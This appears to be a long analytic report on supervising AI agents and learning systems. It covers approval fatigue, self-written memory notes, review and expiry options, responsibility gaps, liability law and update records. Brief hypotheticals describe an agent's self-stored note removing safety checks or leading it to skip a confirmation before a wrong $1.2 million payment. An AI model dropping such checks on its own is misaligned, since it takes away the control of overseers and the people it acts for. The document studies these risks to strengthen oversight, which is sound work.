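Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can assess them. Repeated requests for permission cause *approval fatigue*, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also do less of the work themselves, so they lose practice at judging it, a problem Bainbridge warned about in plant operators.

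The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat quick approvals as evidence of good work, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

This position paper supports its case with earlier experiments, research on programmers and users' own accounts. The evidence for lasting mental decline, which includes an early study of brain activity in people writing essays, is weaker than the evidence for inattention. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper describes it only as potential.

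Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent prompts the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that explanations help, but point out that a tired user may not read them and that no display can correct a workplace target that rewards fast approval.

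Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, and asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's. They also propose planting known errors. For stored notes, this could mean putting a faulty note in a test project and checking whether anyone removes it.

### Whether people notice faulty notes

Evidence about agents correcting faulty notes is better than evidence about people doing so. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes notes that cite the lines of code they rely on, which the agent is supposed to check before using a note. GitHub planted false notes that contradicted the code, and its agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the notes. This works for facts about code, but an agent can't check a note such as "the user doesn't want to be asked" against the code.

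People correct some notes once they see the effects. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant had to correct an invented romantic history for a fictional character, and another objected that the AI always treated them as introverted. Both noticed because the error appeared in the conversation. When a note stops an agent from asking a question, people see no sign of it until something goes wrong.

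Users may not recognise that some notes are wrong even when they read them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and a memory system that then recorded this as the user's own choice. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), an experiment with 184 people, found that users misremember which work they did with AI help. The experiment did not test stored rules, but it gives some reason to doubt that users will always remember whether a preference was theirs.

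Reading a note may not reveal its danger. Liang and colleagues rated notes by how broad a permission they stated, and the narrower ones still led to unsafe actions 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the broadest. A reviewer therefore needs to see how the agent behaves with the note, at least for notes that affect when the agent asks or checks.

### Four ways to control stored changes

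Suppose an agent stores three notes and takes 40 actions each working day. A supervisor who approves every note handles about 60 requests a month. A weekly review covers 15 notes at once, but a faulty note is in place for half a week on average before the review and can influence 100 actions in that time. If no one reviews the notes and they expire after four weeks, a faulty one can influence 800 actions.

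| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each note | A bad note can be stopped before it has any effect | Frequent requests encourage automatic approval |
| Review notes in batches | The reviewer can see patterns and contradictions | Notes may take effect before the review |
| Let notes expire | Outdated notes disappear without anyone's attention | A harmful note may last for weeks, or longer if use renews it |
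| Keep earlier versions | Staff can trace and reverse a change | Someone must notice the problem first |

A request for approval should state where the note will apply. Since May 2026, GitHub has shown whether a new note is a personal preference or a fact visible to everyone working on the project. A shared fact deserves more care because one person's approval changes the agent's behaviour for colleagues too.

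A reviewer who sees several notes together could notice that three of them each remove a different safety check. Reviewing in batches works best if the changes wait for the review, as they can with dreaming. Claude Code also has a command that checks instruction files for outdated or conflicting text and proposes edits, which take effect only when the user asks.

Expiry suits temporary facts. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* thought a week was long enough to remember a passing mood. Copilot deletes notes that go unused for 28 days, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, so a harmful permission that the agent uses every day could survive. Permissions should expire on a fixed date, however often the agent uses them.

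Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session produced each note and lets developers restore earlier versions. Restoring a note does not recover a deleted archive or a payment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that consequential actions may be impossible to roll back. Users should also check that deletion works as they expect. If someone asks Copilot to forget a note stored online, the agent only marks it down, and deleting it permanently requires a change in the settings.

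These options work better together. Every note should have a version history, and ordinary notes can wait for a weekly review. A person should approve any note that grants a permission or changes how the agent checks its work. Liang and colleagues also suggest asking the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. Asking first is probably the most valuable safeguard if software outside the model enforces it, because it still works when a reviewer has misjudged the note.

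### When agents can learn freely

For minor work, this supervision may take more time than it saves. If each approval takes 30 seconds, a programmer who reviews 60 notes a month spends half an hour on them, and a company with 1,000 programmers spends 500 hours. *Regulating AI Agents* argues more broadly that oversight can undermine an agent's main benefit, its ability to work alone.

Letting agents learn freely also has measurable benefits. In GitHub's trial, developers merged 90 percent of the changes proposed by agents with memory, compared with 83 percent for agents without it. Developers can merge incorrect changes, but a difference of 7 percentage points is substantial. If an agent learns the wrong format for naming log files, a colleague can correct the names in minutes. The agent may also learn faster from such mistakes than it would if a user had to approve every lesson.

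A note that an agent writes during minor work may later affect something more serious, as happened with the payment configuration. GitHub limits notes about a project to that project, which helps unless the project also contains payment or security settings. An agent that tidies test files can be allowed to write its own notes if the agent that handles payments cannot read them.

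## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

An agent might send $1.2 million to the wrong account after a note it wrote for itself led it to skip a confirmation. The programmer did not approve the payment, the developer did not write the note, and neither expected this to happen. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame. The answer affects who should pay for the harm and what an organisation should record beforehand.

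### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that machines which learn in operation can cause harm for which nobody is fairly responsible. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes how it will behave. An operator who follows the manual has control and accepts responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
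3. A learning machine changes its rules after it leaves the factory, in response to conditions its maker never saw. The manual no longer describes its behaviour, so neither operator nor manufacturer can predict or control it.
4. Neither of them has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, so it would be unjust to blame either.

In one of Matthias's examples, a group of lifts that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The lifts learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but not what the lifts will do on a given morning.

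Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This concession weakens the argument considerably. The developer of the heating controller could know that boilers break down, though not when, and that the weekly rule would respond by raising the gain. People can see that a kind of failure is likely and put a limit on it without predicting a particular action.

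Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, doubt that developers can separate a neural network's foreseeable errors from its unforeseeable ones. Training starts from random numbers and uses random batches of data, and the finished network is too complex to understand. Developers would then be responsible for all of the network's errors or for none. Søgaard and Stamatiou add that human actions are just as hard to separate in this way, so neural networks create no special gap in responsibility.

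This conclusion depends on a strict definition of "foreseeable", which covers only events that most people would give a high probability. A 1 percent chance of a fatal overdose would not qualify, yet a hospital that knew of the risk and did nothing would deserve blame. Developers can estimate such rates by testing, even if they can't predict which patient will receive the wrong dose.

### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

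Someone who can't predict what a machine will do may still be responsible for choosing to use it. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the example of a person who uses dangerous equipment that works at random and who is responsible for any harm it does. Nyholm argues that a self-driving car works in collaboration with people who set its goals, supervise it and can stop it or change its software. The harder problem is deciding which of these people is most responsible.

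Software updates can affect who is responsible for what an automated system does. In February 2016, a Google test car hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some responsibility and promised to improve the software. That May, a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla maintained that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but it also promised better sensors. Nyholm suggests that when a company keeps updating a car it has sold, the owner chooses the destination but the company determines how the car gets there, which gives the company a continuing share of the responsibility.

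This reply is weaker when users don't know what they have chosen. A hospital that buys a program believing its rules are fixed has not accepted the risks of nightly retraining. Nyholm also acknowledges that a real responsibility gap could arise if people lost the ability to stop or update a machine.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the argument as saying that if people can trace the harm to somebody, that person is responsible. If they cannot, and a machine is not a fitting target for blame, then the demand for someone to blame is mistaken and no responsibility is missing.

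Tigard is right that harm can occur without a culprit. But a patient injured after an unapproved update may also want compensation, an explanation and some assurance that it won't happen again. Someone can owe the patient these things without being to blame for the injury.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has run several problems together. An overnight update to a dosing program could create all four of the gaps they distinguish:

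- *Culpability.* The developer, the approver and the doctor each contributed to an overdose, but each has a fair excuse.
- *Moral accountability.* The doctor cannot explain to the patient why the dose has changed.
- *Public accountability.* A public hospital cannot explain the change to citizens, because the company that made it keeps the details secret.
- *Active responsibility.* The engineers don't realise that preventing harm from the update is part of their job, or lack the means to do it.

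The culpability gap is older than learning machines, since large organisations have long spread decisions over so many people that no individual is clearly at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some such gaps are unavoidable, but they disagree with Simpson and Müller, who compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but not for AI.

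This analysis is the most useful of the replies for assigning roles. An organisation can tell engineers and approvers their duties before anything goes wrong, and keep the information needed to explain an update. It can do both without settling whether anyone would deserve blame.

### Meaningful human control over decisions and updates

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the control people need to remain responsible for what a system does, and gives two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. The account began with autonomous weapons.

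*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Good past results are therefore not enough, and testers also have to ask what the system would do if the relevant facts were different.

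*Tracing* means that a system's actions should be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designs or interacts with it, as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians. That person may have had this understanding well before the harm occurred. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

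Both conditions can apply to an update as well as to a decision:

| | A decision | An update |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking** | Would the program lower the dose if the patient's kidneys were failing? | Would the rule have stayed the same if there had been no good reason to change it? |
| **Tracing** | Does someone understand why the program might recommend this dose, and accept that they must answer for it? | Does someone understand what the program can learn and from which data, and accept that they must answer for it? |

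When the boiler broke, the heating controller's update failed the tracking test, because a broken boiler was no reason to raise the gain. Its decisions to open the valve still passed that test. The update might have passed the tracing test if the developer knew that a broken boiler would cause the controller to raise the gain and released it anyway. The developer would then have been clearly responsible for the bad update.

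Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do their job properly. A pilot should do this before a flight, but has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of it. If the engineers or inspectors have failed, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers must make the check possible. A doctor whose program retrains every night would need to repeat the check every morning, which is realistic only if the developer explains what has changed.

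The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system should follow, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about this. A hospital manager may want shorter stays while a doctor wants fewer relapses, and an update that serves one aim may harm the other. Whoever sets the learning objective should therefore record whose aims it serves.

### Operators who absorb the blame

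After an accident, blame often falls on the person nearest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out. This meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but it made the valve appear closed. Misled by this and other readings, the operators cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but it also blamed their training, confusing procedures, the design of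 the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

The law can also put people in this position. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that US pilots are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a count of more than forty US government policies that require human involvement in automated decisions. They argue that regulators often add a person without working out what that person should do. They list nine possible roles, and treat correcting errors and being accountable for them as separate roles. An organisation that assigns a person only accountability has probably created a crumple zone.

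Elish's argument does not excuse every operator. Someone who ignored a clear warning, despite having the time and means to respond, deserves some of the blame. To judge this fairly, investigators need to know what the operator could see and do at the time. If the system learns, they also need to know which decision rule it was using then.

### Who pays when the system has changed

The main options for legal liability give different people a reason to prevent harm:

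| Option | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for fault | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | The victim has to prove the failure, and the rule may have changed since |
| Continuing product liability | The developer, for defects in a product it still controls, even if it was careful | Developers may hold back useful updates |
| Liability that passes to the deploying organisation | The deploying organisation, even if it was careful | It may be unable to change how the system learns |
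| Shared insurance or a tax | All users together | No single party has much reason to improve |

An opinion article in Mint argues that liability should pass to the deploying organisation once a model's developer has built safeguards that survive later training, much as an electricity company's liability ends at the household meter. This rule suits cases where a law firm trains its own copy of a model on its own files, but it suits Cursor's coding model much less well, because Cursor itself trains and releases each new version and could hardly disclaim liability for its own changes.

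The cost of preventing harm also matters when assigning liability. Suppose bad updates to a dosing program would cause £500,000 of harm a year across 100 hospitals. The developer could prevent all of it with a test costing £50,000, or each hospital could prevent its own £5,000 share with checks costing £4,000. If the hospitals are liable, each has reason to pay for its own checks, at a total cost of £400,000. If the developer is liable, it has reason to run the test, which prevents the same harm for an eighth of the price. Liable hospitals could also pay the developer to run the test, but they would first have to know that it was possible.

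European law is moving towards holding manufacturers liable for defects that arise after a product is sold. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but this defence fails if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as the manufacturer.

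The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data. Matthias's executive could not use it to claim for a missed deal, which is a purely financial loss. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate law on AI liability, so claims based on fault still depend mainly on national law. In the United States, product liability is largely state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

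Compensation doesn't make anyone inside an organisation responsible for stopping a bad update. An article in National Law Review proposes that firms document a person's approval before a model modifies itself, and name a senior individual who answers for a highly autonomous system. US securities firms already have to name the people who supervise their automated trading systems. Under the article's proposal, the named person would have the authority to pause the system and would have to understand it well enough to know when to do so. Without that authority and understanding, a senior person would take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

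### What the update record should contain

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) distinguishes gaps that concern knowledge from misalignments of control. Good records can supply missing knowledge and show that the wrong person had control, but someone still has to reassign that control.

| What to record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The version of the rule behind each decision, and the inputs it received | Whether a harmful decision came from a new rule |
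| The data used for the update, and any data excluded | Whether the system learned from a fault or an unusual period |
| Who or what proposed the update | Whether a person or the system started the change |
| Who approved it, when, and what evidence they saw | Whether the approver had a fair chance to refuse |
| The tests, the pass marks set in advance, the results and any failed attempts | Whether someone skipped or repeated a test |
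| What the operators learned about the update | Whether they had reason to check the system again |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Whether there were signs of trouble before the harm |
| Alarms, stops and rollbacks, with times | How long the bad rule stayed in use after a warning |

If nobody approved an individual update, the record should name the people who set the update's limits. For a language-model agent, the record should also include each stored note and the session that produced it.

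The record must show which version of the system was actually running. An entry stating that someone ordered a rollback does not show that the rollback took place. At Three Mile Island, a similar gap misled operators when an indicator light showed that a valve had been signalled to close, but the valve was stuck open. The organisation should also keep old versions so that investigators can run a disputed case through each of them. Since both the developer and the operator may later want to change an entry that reflects badly on them, neither should be able to do so without leaving a trace.

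Some systems learn too fast for anyone to attach a name and a reason to each change. The networks in NASA's F-15, at 80 updates a second, could change 288,000 times an hour. The engineers of such a system can instead save its parameters at regular intervals, and again whenever it reaches a limit or a person intervenes.

The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short for records of system updates, because the Product Liability Directive generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product goes on sale. Under the directive, courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not, so a developer with poor records may lose a case it could have won.

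### Reading the record after an accident

Suppose a hospital program recommends doses of a blood thinner that leaves the body through the kidneys. A doctor approves each dose, and the chief pharmacist approves each update. After a patient bleeds, investigators find these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday, 14:00 | The developer's software proposes version 12. Its training data include 400 patients from a new clinic, whose kidney results are missing |
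| Tuesday, 10:00 | The overall error rate falls from 6 to 5 percent. The developer's staff skip a required test on patients without kidney results |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The developer sends the pharmacist a summary stating that version 12 passed every required test |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | The pharmacist approves the update |
| Wednesday, 02:00 | Version 12 goes into service, and doctors receive a notice that accuracy has improved |
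| Thursday, 20:00 | Doctors have changed 8 of the first 60 doses, when they usually change about 2 in 60. The count goes only to the developer, in a report due on Monday |
| Friday, 11:00 | A doctor accepts a dose of 7 mg. The screen does not show that the patient's kidney result is missing |
| Saturday, 09:00 | The patient has a serious bleed |
| Saturday, 10:00 | The pharmacist restores version 11, which takes 20 minutes |

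The investigators run Friday's case through version 11, which recommends 4 mg. That version lowered the dose when a kidney result was missing, but version 12 had learned to treat such patients as healthy. The comparison shows that the update raised the dose, but it can't prove that the patient would have been safe on 4 mg.

The doctor could have refused the dose but had little reason to. Seven milligrams was an ordinary amount, and neither the screen nor the notice showed that results were missing. Without the update record, the hospital's files would show only that the doctor approved 7 mg and the patient bled.

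The pharmacist could have stopped the update but approved it, relying on a false summary. Asking for the results for each group of patients might have revealed the missing test.

The developer had the best chance to prevent the harm. Its staff skipped a required test and then reported that the program had passed. They also missed a later warning of 8 changes in 60 doses, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand such periods. The hospital shares responsibility for the resulting delay because it had agreed to an arrangement in which nobody on its staff saw the count. If the pharmacist had received the count on Thursday evening, version 11 could have been back in service before the doctor saw the patient.
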